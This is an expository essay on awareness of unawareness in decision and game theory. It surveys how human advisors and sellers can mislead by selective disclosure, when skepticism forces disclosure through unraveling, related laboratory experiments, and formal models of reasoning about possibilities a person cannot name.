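# Awareness of unawareness as a defense against selective advisors

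## What it means to know that one has not thought of everything

People take advice partly because an advisor may have thought of things that they have not. The same gap lets the advisor steer their decisions without lying, by mentioning some possibilities and leaving out others. Economists and logicians study this problem as unawareness, which means not having conceived of a possibility at all. Much of their work describes people who do not notice that anything is missing, but real people often suspect that something is. Researchers call this suspicion awareness of unawareness, though some prefer "introspective unawareness". How far it protects people against an advisor with something to hide depends on what they can do when they suspect they have missed something but do not know what.

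An investor asks a broker where to put her savings. The broker knows that the exchange rate is equally likely to turn out favorable or unfavorable, and that the best asset depends on which. The investor has never thought about exchange rates. *Iterated Revelation* (Piermont, 2023) gives payoffs for three assets in this case. To the investor, the first is worth 4 if the rate is favorable, the second 6 if it is unfavorable, and the third 2 if it is favorable; each is worth nothing otherwise. The broker gets 0, 2 and 4 from them, respectively, whatever the rate, perhaps because the commissions differ.

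An investor who cannot tell the two cases apart sees only the assets' average values, which are 2, 3 and 1. She buys the second asset, expecting 3, and the broker gets 2. If he explained exchange rates, she would take the first asset when the rate is favorable and the second when it is not. Her expected payoff would rise to 5 and his would fall to 1, so he does not mention them. Nothing he has said is false, and her estimate of 3 is correct as an average. She is also unlikely to notice the omission from experience, since over many such investments she would earn about what she expected.

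### Uncertainty, unawareness and the suspicion of a gap

Not knowing whether something will happen is different from never having thought of it. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, illustrates both with one firm, whose shares are worth $100. A potential buyer knows that an innovation might add $20 to each share, but not whether it will. This is ordinary uncertainty, because she has the possibility in mind even if she finds it hard to put a probability on it.

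The same firm faces a possible lawsuit that would take $20 off each share. The owner knows of the threat, but the buyer has never considered it. This is unawareness, which Schipper describes as a lack of conception rather than of information. A buyer who thought the lawsuit impossible would gladly bet against it, but an unaware buyer has no view to bet on. In a paper on how unawareness shows up in preferences, Schipper defines a person as unaware of an event when both the event and its negation are "null" for her, meaning that changing what an option pays in either case doesn't affect how she ranks it.

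Now suppose the buyer reflects that the owner has run the firm for years and probably knows of things affecting its price that have never occurred to her. She still cannot name the lawsuit, but she has awareness of unawareness because she knows, or at least thinks it possible, that her list is incomplete. *Interactive Awareness of Unawareness* (Schipper, 2022) gives the example of a German who hears an Inuit say "today we got muruaneq", using a word for a kind of soft, deep snow. The German cannot picture what would make the sentence true or false, yet must realize that it is about something. In slides on the same work, Schipper calls this a lack of comprehension to distinguish it from both ignorance and lack of conception.

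A person can know that some possibilities escape her, but she cannot know which ones, because to identify a possibility is already to have thought of it. The popular phrase "unknown unknowns" obscures the distinction. The Unawareness Project, a research initiative that Schipper runs, uses the phrase for both lack of comprehension and lack of conception. The difference matters to someone taking advice, because only a person who suspects a gap has a reason to act on it.

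*Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies* (Lei and Zhao, 2021) describes an investor who is "unaware of her unawareness". She has considered only some of the economic conditions that could arise, and she doesn't suspect that there are others. She must decide which investments a financial expert may choose on her behalf. She allows some very aggressive ones because she can't think of any circumstances in which he would pick them, although he can. The fewer conditions she has considered, the more options she tends to allow, which gives the expert more reason not to tell her about the rest.

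Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, argue on two grounds that it is reasonable to suspect gaps one cannot point to. Everyone has run into possibilities they had not considered, so it is natural to expect more. Everyone can also see other people overlooking things, and has little reason to think themselves the exception. Both arguments are inductive, and neither indicates how much is missing or where. *Knowing that you do not know everything* (2026) points out that a person who learns of something new can conclude that she did not know everything before, but cannot tell whether she does now. A client whose advisor reveals one overlooked risk therefore still cannot tell whether there are others.

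### Advice that is true and incomplete

Theorists call the advisor the sender and the person advised the receiver. The sender, who knows more, tells the receiver something, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. How much the sender can mislead the receiver depends on what the receiver can check.

In cheap talk, such as a broker calling an asset a bargain, a message costs nothing to send and the receiver cannot check it, so it may be false. In verifiable disclosure, the sender may withhold facts but cannot fake them. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, use the example of restaurants with hygiene grades. A restaurant can leave its grade out of the window, but it cannot truthfully post an A that the inspectors never gave. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, also model verifiable disclosure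 and costly falsification of information separately. In the standard theory of disclosure, as *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* summarizes it, a receiver who assumes the worst about every omission forces the facts out, a process known as unraveling. This requires the receiver to notice the omission, and a diner who has never heard of hygiene grades will not notice that one is missing.

Telling someone about a possibility resembles verifiable disclosure in that it needs no further proof. Once the broker has explained exchange-rate risk, the investor has the idea. Piermont notes that experts can pretend to have thought of less than they have, but not more, since that would require expressing something they are unable to express.

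Becoming aware of a possibility does not tell someone how likely it is. Halpern and Piermont distinguish becoming aware of a claim from learning that it is true, even when both happen at the same time. A buyer who hears that the firm might face a lawsuit can now think about lawsuits, but she does not yet know whether one is coming. If the owner adds that the chance is tiny, that remark is cheap talk unless he can back it with documents. A sender can therefore mislead by dwelling on a remote possibility as well as by keeping quiet about a serious one.

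For people who suspect that they have missed something, the bare mention of a new possibility can be informative. In an example from the same paper, one person watches another behave oddly and concludes that the other is irrational. The observer then becomes aware of a fact he had overlooked. He has learned nothing about the other person, but he now knows that he did not fully understand the situation, so he thinks it more likely that the odd behavior had a good reason.

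A selective advisor is a sender who says nothing false but chooses which truths and possibilities to mention. This happens when the sender knows of possibilities that the receiver does not, and the two want different decisions in at least some cases. Such an advisor may still tell the receiver about new possibilities. In a second version of Piermont's example, the investor has never heard of the second asset either. Without advice, she buys the first, which is worth 2 to her on average and nothing to the broker. If he tells her everything, she gets 5 and he gets 1. If he tells her about the second asset but not the exchange rate, she gets 3 and he gets 2, so he does that. The investor ends up better off than she would have been without advice and has every reason to think him helpful, but she gets 2 less than if he had told her everything.

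Contractors may also be selective in what they tell clients. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness*, Francetich and Schipper (2025) study a client who does not realize how widely a contractor's costs can vary. If she has overlooked only the possibility of high costs, every contractor who has such costs tells her, because otherwise her offer would not cover his expenses. If she has overlooked only the possibility of low costs, no contractor mentions it.

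Even excellent lie detection does little here, because polygraphs, fact-checkers and penalties for false statements apply only to what someone says. Everything the broker says about the new asset is true, and he never mentions the exchange rate. A direct question ("does this depend on the exchange rate?") would make it hard for him to avoid the subject, but only an investor who already has the concept can ask it. An investor who suspects a gap can ask something vaguer, such as whether there is anything else she should consider. If he answers with a flat "no", he has lied, and a lie detector might catch him. But he can instead offer another true and harmless detail, or say that nobody can list everything that might affect an investment.

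### States, actions and causes

The investor in the second example was unaware of both a possible state of the world and an available action. An exchange-rate movement is a state, because it happens or doesn't happen regardless of what she does. Investing in an asset she has not heard of is an action. Lei and Zhao divide the economic literature on contracts in the same way, into work on people unaware of possible states and work on people unaware of available actions. The distinction also applies to everyday consultations, where a doctor may know of an illness (a state) or a treatment (an action) that the patient has never heard of.

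A person can also overlook a feature or cause that affects the value of something they already know about. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) retells the story of a governor in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. Local people bred snakes for the money, and many escaped, leaving the city with more cobras than before. The governor knew about bounties and about snakes but missed a link between them. In the paper's numerical version, he expects a payoff of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but gets −5. Some overlooked consequences are even harder to anticipate because nobody has words for them. Karni and Vierø give the discovery of HIV and of the structure of DNA as examples.

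The governor at least found out. Halpern and colleagues compare him with an imaginary tribe whose members perform a ritual before every sunrise because they believe the sun would not rise without it. They never skip a day, so they never see evidence against this belief. The investor with the broker is closer to the tribe than to the governor, because the asset she keeps buying performs roughly as she expects.

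What is missing affects what caution can achieve. If the buyer of the firm has overlooked a lawsuit, the purchase itself may harm her, and she can escape the harm by declining to buy. If the investor has overlooked an asset, the options she does know about may be worth just what she thinks, and her loss is a gain she never hears of. Declining does nothing to recover it. An overlooked cause is awkward in another way, since it can upset her estimate of what her own precautions will do. (The categories overlap at the edges: snake breeding was a missing cause for the governor and an available action for the breeders.)

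### What the suspicion might be good for

Two receivers want the same things, face the same sender and have overlooked the same possibility, but only one of them suspects that something is missing. Which inferences, decision rules or commitments are available only to that receiver, and what are their drawbacks?

The receiver can draw inferences from what the sender says or leaves unsaid, follow a decision rule such as guarding against the worst that could happen, or commit in advance to a way of responding, so that the sender knows what disclosure will bring. She has to do each of these without a description of the possibility she is missing. Formal models differ in how much of this reasoning they include. Halpern and colleagues stress that someone who is aware of her unawareness cannot predict what observation would overturn her view of the world, though she can still guess how likely a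 surprise is and how much it would be worth. Piermont allows the receiver somewhat more, because she can also plan around consequences, for example by deciding to propose an option if the expert reveals that it has a certain payoff.

A defense can succeed by getting the sender to disclose more, or by limiting the damage when the sender does not. In the broker's first example, the unsuspecting investor gets 3 and a fully informed one gets 5, so no defense could be worth more than 2 to her. But if a different broker has told her everything and she turns down his advice because something might be missing, she loses whatever following it would have gained her. Both brokers say only true things, and she has to decide how to treat their advice before she knows which broker she has.

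## How skepticism forces disclosure, and why unawareness breaks it

A receiver who knows exactly what an advisor might be leaving out can treat any omission as bad news until he proves otherwise, so she does not need to find out whether he is selective. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that this attitude can make even a reluctant advisor disclose everything. Milgrom and John Roberts published another version of the argument in 1986.

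### Silence as bad news

A dealer has a used machine for sale. Depending on its condition, it is worth $1,000, $400, $200 or $100 to the buyer, and each value is equally likely. The dealer knows its condition. He can show the buyer an inspection report, which he cannot forge, or say nothing. The buyer pays whatever she expects the machine to be worth.

If every dealer kept quiet, the buyer would pay the average value, $425. That price suits every dealer except the one with the $1,000 machine, who can get its full value by showing his report. The buyer knows he would show it, so she concludes that a silent dealer has one of the other three machines. These are worth $233 on average, and she will pay no more than that without a report. The dealer with the $400 machine now does better by showing his report too. The remaining two machines are worth $150 on average, so the dealer with the $200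 machine also shows his. That leaves only the $100 machine, whose dealer gets $100 whether or not he shows his report.

The buyer ends up paying the right price for every machine without asking any questions. The argument also covers half-truths. In Milgrom and Roberts's version, the seller may prove only that the quality lies within some range, and the buyer then acts as if it were at the bottom of that range. A dealer who proves that his machine is worth at least $200 therefore gets $200. *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2021) takes this version as its starting point.

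This result suggests that voluntary disclosure can make a legal requirement unnecessary if the facts are verifiable and cheap to reveal. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) credits the result with inspiring certification agencies and truth-in-advertising laws.

### What the argument takes for granted

The dealer has to be able to prove what he has. Heifetz and colleagues point out that it is enough for each quality level to have one document that reveals it exactly. Proof also has to be cheap, though not necessarily free. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), costs rule out full disclosure only if some sellers would do worse by paying to prove the truth than by letting buyers assume the worst. If a report costs $40, the dealer with the $200 machine keeps $160 by showing one, compared with $100 if the buyer assumes the worst, so the outcome is the same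 as before. If it costs $150, he would keep only $50, so he stays silent, and machines without a report sell for $150.

The buyer also has to know that the dealer is informed. Suppose there is an even chance that the dealer has never had the machine inspected, and that he cannot prove this. The buyer then can't tell whether a silent dealer is uninformed or hiding a bad report, and pays about $333 for a machine without a report. Dealers with $1,000 and $400 machines still show their reports, but those with $200 and $100 machines can stay silent and pass as uninformed.

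The buyer must also know what the appraiser wants. An appraiser who secretly works for a rival bidder would keep quiet about a good machine rather than a bad one. If the buyer isn't sure whom he works for, she cannot tell whether his silence means the machine is good or bad.

In all these variations, the buyer has the four possible values in mind. Unraveling depends on her ability to reason about information she did not receive. At each step she asks what a dealer with a particular machine would have done, which she can do only if she can think of that machine. *Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions* (2024) makes the same point about verifiable disclosure in general, which works by ruling out values along a dimension the receiver already has in mind.

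Disclosure breaks down more severely when this premise fails than when the others do. A buyer who thinks the dealer may be uninformed still marks down a machine without a report, from $425 to $333. Her weaker skepticism still gives some dealers a reason to disclose. But a buyer who has never thought of some defect, and does not suspect that she has missed anything, will not mark the machine down at all for the dealer's silence about it.

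### How caution leads to skepticism

The usual proof of unraveling uses an equilibrium, in which each side correctly anticipates what the other will do. Heifetz and colleagues doubt that this makes sense under unawareness, because a buyer who learns of a new possibility halfway through a deal has had no chance to find out how sellers behave towards people who know about it. They instead propose prudent rationalizability, which relies only on what a careful person could work out by reasoning about the other side.

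The method starts with every strategy open to both sides. In each round, both sides discard the strategies that no cautious belief about the other side could justify. A cautious belief, which game theorists call a full-support belief, gives some probability, however small, to every strategy that the other side has not yet discarded and that fits what has happened so far.

Without the requirement of caution, the dealer with the $1,000 machine could be certain that the buyer will pay $1,000 even if he shows her nothing, and she could be certain that only dealers with the best machine show nothing. These beliefs are consistent with each other, so his silence can't be ruled out. A cautious dealer, however, has to allow for some chance that she will pay less. Silence then earns him less than $1,000 on average, while the report earns him exactly $1,000, so he shows it. In the next round, the buyer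 accounts for this and won't pay more than $400 without a report. The dealer with the $400 machine then has the same reason to show his report, and the reasoning continues down the quality levels. With four levels, the buyer becomes fully skeptical in the seventh round.

The buyer therefore becomes skeptical through a process that begins with a seller who cannot count on her being generous. Pierpaolo Battigalli's earlier analysis, from 2006, assumed skepticism from the start by requiring the receiver to give some probability to the lowest quality consistent with the message. Heifetz and colleagues wanted a rule for any game. Their method also gives a prediction for each round, so experimenters can estimate how many steps of reasoning people take.

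This kind of caution is limited because full-support beliefs cover only what a person has already conceived of. A cautious buyer allows for every kind of dealer she can imagine, including very unlikely ones, but she gives no probability to a defect that has never crossed her mind. Heifetz and colleagues quote an anonymous referee who argued that caution is especially natural under unawareness, because people realize that others may act for reasons they themselves cannot yet see. This is close to awareness of unawareness, but the formal definition of caution captures only part of it. The definition stops the buyer from dismissing any action she knows of but does not extend to qualities she does not know of.

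### A buyer who has missed a dimension

Heifetz and colleagues show the effect of this limit with a product whose quality has two dimensions. The first is low (L) or high (H), and the second is a feature that is either ordinary (0) or special (∗). The special version makes a good product better and a poor one worse, much as a long contract helps a buyer whose supplier is reliable and hurts one whose supplier is not. The buyer therefore wants the fewest units of L∗, more of L0, still more of H0, and the most of H∗, while the seller always wants to sell more.

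*Disclosure under Unawareness* (Li and Schipper, 2025) later tested this example in an experiment. Its labels for the qualities are different, but the payoffs follow the same order. The table shows what the buyer earned for each quantity.

| Units bought | L∗ | L0 | H0 | H∗ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 20 | 16 | 14 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 | 24 | 22 |
| 3 | 8 | 20 | 36 | 28 |
| 4 | 2 | 14 | 24 | 40 |

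The buyer's best purchase is one unit of L∗, two of L0, three of H0 or four of H∗. A buyer who knows about both dimensions sees these as four ranked quality levels, just like the four machines. If a seller admits that quality is low but says nothing about the feature, she assumes the worst and buys only one unit. Every seller ends up revealing what he has or letting her infer it, so she always buys the right amount.

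Now suppose she has never heard of the feature, and the seller knows this. She takes a low-quality product to be L0 and a high-quality one to be H0, because these are the only versions she can picture. She is still skeptical about quality, the dimension she knows. If the seller is vague about whether quality is low or high, she assumes it is low, so he cannot hide low quality from her.

A seller with L∗ doesn't mention the feature, so the buyer buys two units when she would buy only one if she knew about it. A seller with H∗ wants to explain it, because she then buys four units instead of three. Sellers with L0 and H0 sell the same amount whether or not they mention it, provided they prove what they have.

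With the payoffs in the table, the buyer of L∗ earns 16 instead of 28. If all four products are equally likely, her average earnings fall from 34 to 31, and the whole loss comes from L∗. When she gets H∗, the seller tells her what she needs to know because he wants to sell more. She may therefore meet some sellers who volunteer information about the feature and others who never mention it, and only the second group includes sellers who are hiding something.

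The seller of L∗ must not mention the feature at all. Even saying that it comes in two versions would make the buyer aware of it. She could then ask why he had not proved which version he was selling, and unraveling would start again. *Raising Bidders' Awareness* explains that a receiver cannot ignore a dimension once she is aware of it, because she must form some belief about it.

The buyer in this example knows what the seller wants and that the seller is fully informed, and the seller can prove every fact at no cost. The buyer lacks only a complete list of what the seller could disclose. The same is true of the diner who has never heard of hygiene grades. Halpern and Piermont assume that a missing grade leaves her beliefs unchanged, so any restaurant with a below-average grade prefers not to disclose it. The assumption is reasonable for someone who suspects nothing, but a diner who suspected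 that such a measure existed might react differently.

Research on other markets shows that advisors and sellers can treat awareness differently from ordinary information. In the auctions that *Raising Bidders' Awareness* studies, a seller does best by revealing everything about the characteristics bidders already know to ask about, but telling them about characteristics they have not thought of can help or hurt the seller. Lei and Zhao find that their financial expert reveals every economic condition to an investor who already knows of many, but only some or none to an investor who knows of few, so the investors who most need disclosure are the least likely to get it.

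One response is to require the seller to disclose. In a model by Li, Peitz and Zhao, mandatory disclosure makes unaware consumers better off, as long as it does not change whether the firm enters the market. A regulator who knows about the missing dimension can thus force disclosure when buyers' skepticism cannot. In the same model, the firm's expected profit falls and consumers gain as more consumers start out aware. Even unaware consumers gain, because having more aware consumers can lower the price but never raises it. Competition may help too. Heifetz and colleagues mention work by Schipper and Woo on election campaigns, where rival candidates can raise issues that voters may be unaware of.

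### Skepticism in the laboratory

The theory assumes that a receiver who knows what could be missing will be skeptical enough about it. Jin and colleagues tested this with 422 participants in a 2016 revision of their study. In each of 45 rounds, the computer paired participants at random and made one member of each pair the sender. It showed the sender a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could report the number truthfully or stay silent, and the receiver then guessed it. Receivers earned more the closer they came to the truth, and senders earned more the higher the guess. Everyone knew all of this, so unawareness played no part. In theory, only senders with a 1 would stay silent, and receivers would take silence to mean 1.

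Senders reported a 4 or a 5 about 95% of the time, but a 2 only 43% of the time and a 1 only 9%. They stayed silent in 35% of rounds, while the theory predicts at most about 20%. Some senders with a 2 or a 3 also kept quiet, so guessing 1 after every silence would have been too low. A fairer test compares receivers' guesses with the numbers senders actually hid. Without feedback, receivers guessed 2.16 on average after a silence, which was 28% too high.

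Practice alone did not fix this. By the last five rounds, the average hidden number had fallen to 1.54, but participants without feedback still guessed between 2 and 2.2. Another group of 90 participants learned the true number after every round, whether or not the sender had reported it. Their guesses fell to 1.43 by the end, close to the true average of 1.33. Yet when asked how often senders reported each number, both groups gave answers that implied almost the same skepticism. Those who got feedback seem to have learned to guess lower after losing money, without learning much about how senders behave.

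To test whether receivers doubted that other participants were clever enough to hide bad numbers, Jin and colleagues had 34 participants play against a computer, after explaining that it would report its number only when doing so increased its earnings. Their guesses after a silence fell by only about 0.2. A separate experiment with numbers from 1 to 10 gave similar results, with an average guess of 3.4 when the average hidden number was 2.6.

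The published version of the study, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), also concludes that many receivers are "insufficiently skeptical" unless they get repeated feedback. Senders, by contrast, predicted receivers' actions accurately on average and withheld information accordingly.

The participants switched between the two roles, so the result can't be explained by clever people facing naive ones. *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (2025) describes a similar pattern in an experiment with buyers and sellers from the same pool. The sellers understood and used deceptive features that the buyers failed to see through. Jin and colleagues suggest that the receiver's task is harder because it involves hypothetical thinking. The dealer with a $200 machine only has to compare two prices, while the buyer has to imagine what several other dealers would have done in that dealer's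 place.

Senders also depart from the theory. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann note that unraveling is generally incomplete in experiments of this kind, and that senders with the worst information are not the only ones who conceal it. They explain this by limited depth of reasoning, meaning that people follow the argument for a few steps and then stop. In the case of the four machines, a buyer who stops early will pay too much when the seller says nothing, even though she knows every machine on the list.

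These results give reason to doubt that a vague suspicion will protect people. Receivers in Jin and colleagues' game knew that the missing item was a number from 1 to 5 and that the sender wanted a high guess, yet they still guessed too high when the sender stayed silent. Learning the hidden number after each round helped them. A buyer who is unaware of a whole dimension cannot count on similar help, because the feedback would first have to make her aware of it.

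Li and Schipper tested the case with a missing dimension in experimental sessions in the United States and China, described in their *Online Appendix for "Disclosure under Unawareness"* (2025). For 15 rounds, participants played a disclosure game in which quality had only one dimension. In the sixteenth, the product also had a feature, "a" or "b", which gave the payoffs in the table above. In the control treatment, both sides learned about the feature before the seller chose a message, while in the unawareness treatment only the seller did. If the seller mentioned the feature, the buyer saw the full payoff table. Otherwise the buyer kept playing without knowing about the feature and found out after the purchase that the seller had chosen not to mention it.

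Li and Schipper's experiment supports the theory's predicted outcome much better than its predicted mechanism. The results were consistent with the prediction of unraveling in the control treatment but not in the unawareness treatment. The theory attributes the lack of unraveling to sellers who keep quiet about the second feature and buyers who notice nothing, but Li and Schipper found that the difference came from sellers who naively brought up the feature and buyers who became confused when they did.

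The instructions in the Chinese sessions suggest one possible source of the confusion. Buyers in the control treatment also first heard of the feature in the sixteenth round, but they could study the payoffs before the seller's message arrived. They also learned that a seller who mentioned the feature had to include the true version. Buyers in the unawareness treatment saw the new payoffs and the message together, on a screen that did not explain this rule. To be skeptical, they would have had to work out what else the seller could have told them about a feature they had just discovered.

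## How a receiver can reason about possibilities it cannot name

A buyer who has never thought of a possible lawsuit cannot think "I am unaware of the lawsuit", because that thought is itself about the lawsuit. She must therefore also be unaware of being unaware of it. She can still suspect that she is missing something, as people often do without having any particular possibility in mind. This kind of suspicion is hard to formalize because the standard way of modeling knowledge has trouble with unawareness of any kind.

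### Why an ordinary list of states leaves no room for unawareness

Economists usually describe uncertainty with a list of states, each a complete description of one way the world might be. An event, such as "the firm faces a lawsuit", is the set of states in which it is true. A person knows an event when it is true in every state she considers possible. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, asked whether this framework could also describe unawareness. They set three conditions. First, if a person is unaware of an event, she does not know that it is true, and she does not know that she does not know it. Second, she never knows, of a particular event, that she is unaware of it. Third, if she is unaware of an event, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

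Each condition sounds harmless, but together they lead to a contradiction. Suppose the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit. Then she is also unaware that she is unaware of it, so she does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of the lawsuit. But nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a particular event, so the statement "she does not know that she is unaware of the lawsuit" is true in every state. This framework treats all statements that are true in every state as the same event, including "it will rain or it won't", and the standard theory assumes that everyone knows that event. The buyer would therefore both know and not know the statement, so she cannot be unaware of the lawsuit.

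Relaxing the assumption does not help much. If people may fail to know such obvious truths but still know whatever follows from what they know, then anyone who is unaware of even one thing knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues also tried a very weak requirement, that someone who is aware of a possibility knows trivial truths about it, such as "if there is a lawsuit, there is a lawsuit". Even then, anyone who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

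Dekel and colleagues use a story about Sherlock Holmes and Watson to show a problem with modeling unawareness as imperfect reasoning about one's own ignorance, as other economists had hoped to do. The dog barks if a man breaks in, and the cat howls if a strange dog does. One night both animals are quiet. Holmes concludes that nobody broke in, but Watson concludes nothing and still considers all three cases possible: a man, a strange dog, or nobody. He seems to be unaware of the human intruder. In the model, however, "Watson is unaware of the human intruder" is the same event as "nobody broke in". Watson is never unaware of that event, so he is aware of exactly what he is unaware of.

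Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to using one list of states for both the ways the analyst thinks the world might be and the ways the person thinks it might be. If the buyer has never thought of lawsuits, the claim that there is a lawsuit should be neither true nor false in the states she pictures. Many later models therefore give her a separate, less detailed list.

Some philosophers and logicians doubt that the theorem proves as much as its title claims. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that ordinary state spaces may well suit two of them. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, objects to defining unawareness through knowledge, as many economists do. Suppose an investor is sure he knows that a firm is profitable, when in fact it is losing money and hiding this through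 fraud. He does not know that the firm is profitable, because it isn't, and he does not know that he does not know, because he thinks he does. On the usual definition, he is unaware of the firm's profitability, even though he has been thinking about it. Holliday models awareness separately from knowledge and finds that slightly weakening one of the three conditions avoids the contradiction. He adds that the investor's overconfidence may still come from unawareness of something else, such as a sophisticated type of fraud that his checks could not have ruled out.

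Neither side in the dispute over how to model unawareness denies that people can suspect a gap. Dekel and colleagues write that a person may well know that he is unaware of some event, and their condition rules out only his knowing which one. They also count only a lack of conception as unawareness, not a lack of comprehension. A doctor in the 1940s was unaware of AIDS, but if someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know. An advisor who merely uses an unfamiliar word therefore ends his client's unawareness in this sense, even if she does not know what the word means.

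### Thinking of "something" without thinking of anything in particular

"I know that there is something I am unaware of" differs from "there is something that I know I am unaware of". Similarly, a passenger may be confident that somebody on a crowded train is a doctor without knowing who. Logicians express the difference with quantifiers, the formal counterparts of "something" and "everything".

*Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) presents a logic in which a person can know that she is unaware of something without being able to name it. A person explicitly knows a sentence if she is aware of it and it is true in every world she considers possible. She is aware of a sentence if she is aware of all the basic statements in it. A buyer who has never thought of lawsuits is unaware of the basic statement "the firm faces a lawsuit", and so of every longer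 sentence that contains it, including "I am unaware that the firm faces a lawsuit". But the sentence "there is some sentence I am unaware of" contains no basic statements, so she is automatically aware of it and can know that it is true. Halpern and Rêgo give the example of family doctors, who know that specialists have heard of things that they haven't and that could improve a patient's treatment.

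An earlier version of the logic could not represent a receiver who was unsure whether she was unaware of something. She could only know that she was unaware of something or know that she was aware of everything. Every possible world used the same language, and a person was aware of the same sentences in every world she considered possible, so if her awareness covered the whole language in one of these worlds, it covered it in all of them. Halpern and Rêgo fixed this by giving each world its own language. A receiver can now consider two worlds possible, one whose language contains only sentences she is aware of and another whose language contains more. Board and Chung independently arrived at the same solution. A client who wonders whether her advisor has told her everything is usually unsure in this way, since she has no proof that anything is missing.

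In *Interactive Awareness of Unawareness*, Schipper reaches a similar result using events instead of sentences, which keeps the model closer to those economists already use. He attaches to each state a "domain of discourse", meaning the things that people can refer to there, whether or not a given person understands them. In his simplest example, a person has two states in mind that she cannot tell apart. Their descriptions are identical, but the domain of one includes an event for which she has no concept. She therefore considers it possible, but not certain, that she is unaware of something.

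A wary receiver needs to believe that someone else is aware of something she is not. Schipper models a client who will consult an expert only if she knows this about him. Schipper's example shows that she can know it, and that it can even be common knowledge between them, although she cannot name anything the expert could tell her. All of Dekel and colleagues' rules about particular events still hold. In another of Schipper's examples, one expert has heard of more things than the other but knows little about whether they are true, while the other has heard of fewer but knows the facts about one of them. The client can know all this about both experts, and so have reason to consult both, without understanding either one's subject.

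A receiver's belief that an advisor knows of possibilities she cannot name is not in itself a reason for distrust. A patient can believe this about an excellent doctor, and it is usually why she made the appointment. She still doesn't know whether the unnamed possibility affects her decision, or whether learning about it would make her more or less inclined to follow the advice. Her suspicion can change what she does only if she gives that possibility some weight against the ones she can name.

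### Putting a value on "something else"

A receiver can do this by adding an unnamed placeholder for whatever she has not conceived of. Halpern and Rêgo, and also Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, model it in games as an imaginary move. Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, gives an example in which two players always receive the same payoff. One of them can stop at once, which gives each of them 4. If she continues, she can choose an option that seems to guarantee 3, or take her chances with options that give 5 or 0 depending on what her partner does. She would never continue just to get 3, because stopping gives her 4.

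But that option can lead to a point where her partner has a move she has never heard of. Suppose she suspects this and adds two imaginary moves there, "something" and "another thing". If she values "something" highly enough, her best plan is to continue, because she expects her partner to choose it. When he makes the real move, she sees it and can include it the next time they play. She imagined two missing moves when there was only one, but the mistake did no harm. She can rely on her partner because their interests are identical. If he were a selective advisor, a move he was keen to make might be good only for him.

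In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) use a different kind of placeholder, an outcome called "none of the above," which they add to the outcomes a person can describe. If she has two options and knows of two outcomes, each option can lead to either outcome or to neither. That gives nine possible combinations, or states, of which she can fully describe four. If she discovers a third outcome, there are sixteen states, of which she can fully describe nine. "None of the above" stays on the list but no longer covers the outcome she discovered.

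The value of an option *f* is then an ordinary expected utility with one extra term:

*V*(*f*) = Σ *P*(*c*) *u*(*c*) + *P*(*x*) *u*\*

The sum runs over the known outcomes *c*, weighting the utility of each by its probability under that option. *P*(*x*) is the probability that the option leads to an outcome not on the list, and *u*\* is the utility she assigns to such an outcome. A low *u*\* represents fear of the unknown, and a high one excitement about it.

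In the earlier example, with utility measured in dollars, the buyer of the firm gives the innovation a 50% chance and so expects each $100 share to be worth $110. Now suppose she allows a 20% chance of an outcome she has not thought of and values it at $60. The share is then worth 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 60 = $100 to her, and she no longer gains by buying. But awareness of unawareness does not by itself make a buyer more cautious. If she were an optimist who valued the unknown outcome at $130, the same 20% chance would raise the share's worth to $114.

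In Karni and Vierø's theory, a discovery, such as an advisor revealing something new, can lower a person's probability of further surprises, raise it or leave it unchanged. They point out that explorers who found new regions of the Earth left fewer to find, while the discovery of the structure of DNA suggested that there was more to learn than anyone had thought.

Karni and Vierø use a single *u*\* for every option. Vierø (2022), in *Lost in objective translation*, argues that people do not think this way, and models a person who can hold several unknowns in mind and attach different ones to different options. Someone deciding whether to have a new vaccine may fear an unknown side effect but have no comparable fear about going without the vaccine. She may also distinguish "something terrible" from "a minor inconvenience" without being able to describe either. Similarly, a client could be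 more suspicious of the unknown in an asset her broker is pushing than in a savings account he never mentioned. Vierø warns that analysts who lump all unknowns together will sometimes mistake sensible choices for irrational ones.

Halpern and colleagues extend their model of overlooked causes in a similar way. A person gives each action *a* a probability ξ(*a*) of producing something that none of her theories can explain, and gives such a surprise the value *v*\*. She values the action at

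ξ(*a*) *v*\* + (1 − ξ(*a*)) × (its ordinary expected value).

The ordinary part includes what she expects to gain from future choices, and she revises the probability of surprise with experience. The formula can also be applied to a single decision, such as that of the governor who paid for dead cobras. He expected a payoff of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. If he had valued a surprise at −5 and thought only the bounty could cause one, he would have dropped the plan at any probability of surprise above one in four.

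None of these calculations would have helped the investor in the first broker example, whose asset performs as she expects. The probability of an outcome missing from her list is zero, as is the probability of a result she cannot explain. She would need a placeholder for a better plan she has not thought of. Karni and Vierø deliberately leave the discovery of new actions for later work. Schipper's game comes closer to providing such a placeholder, since an imaginary move in it can represent an opportunity as well as a danger.

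### Where the numbers come from

All of these models require a probability or a value for something that the person cannot describe. Schipper notes that he has no theory of how players evaluate imaginary outcomes, and makes the payoffs part of the game. Halpern and colleagues also take as given the probability and value of a surprise, and the rule for revising the probability. The governor would have been right to drop the bounty if he had valued a surprise at −5, but −5 was the value of what actually happened, which he had no way to predict.

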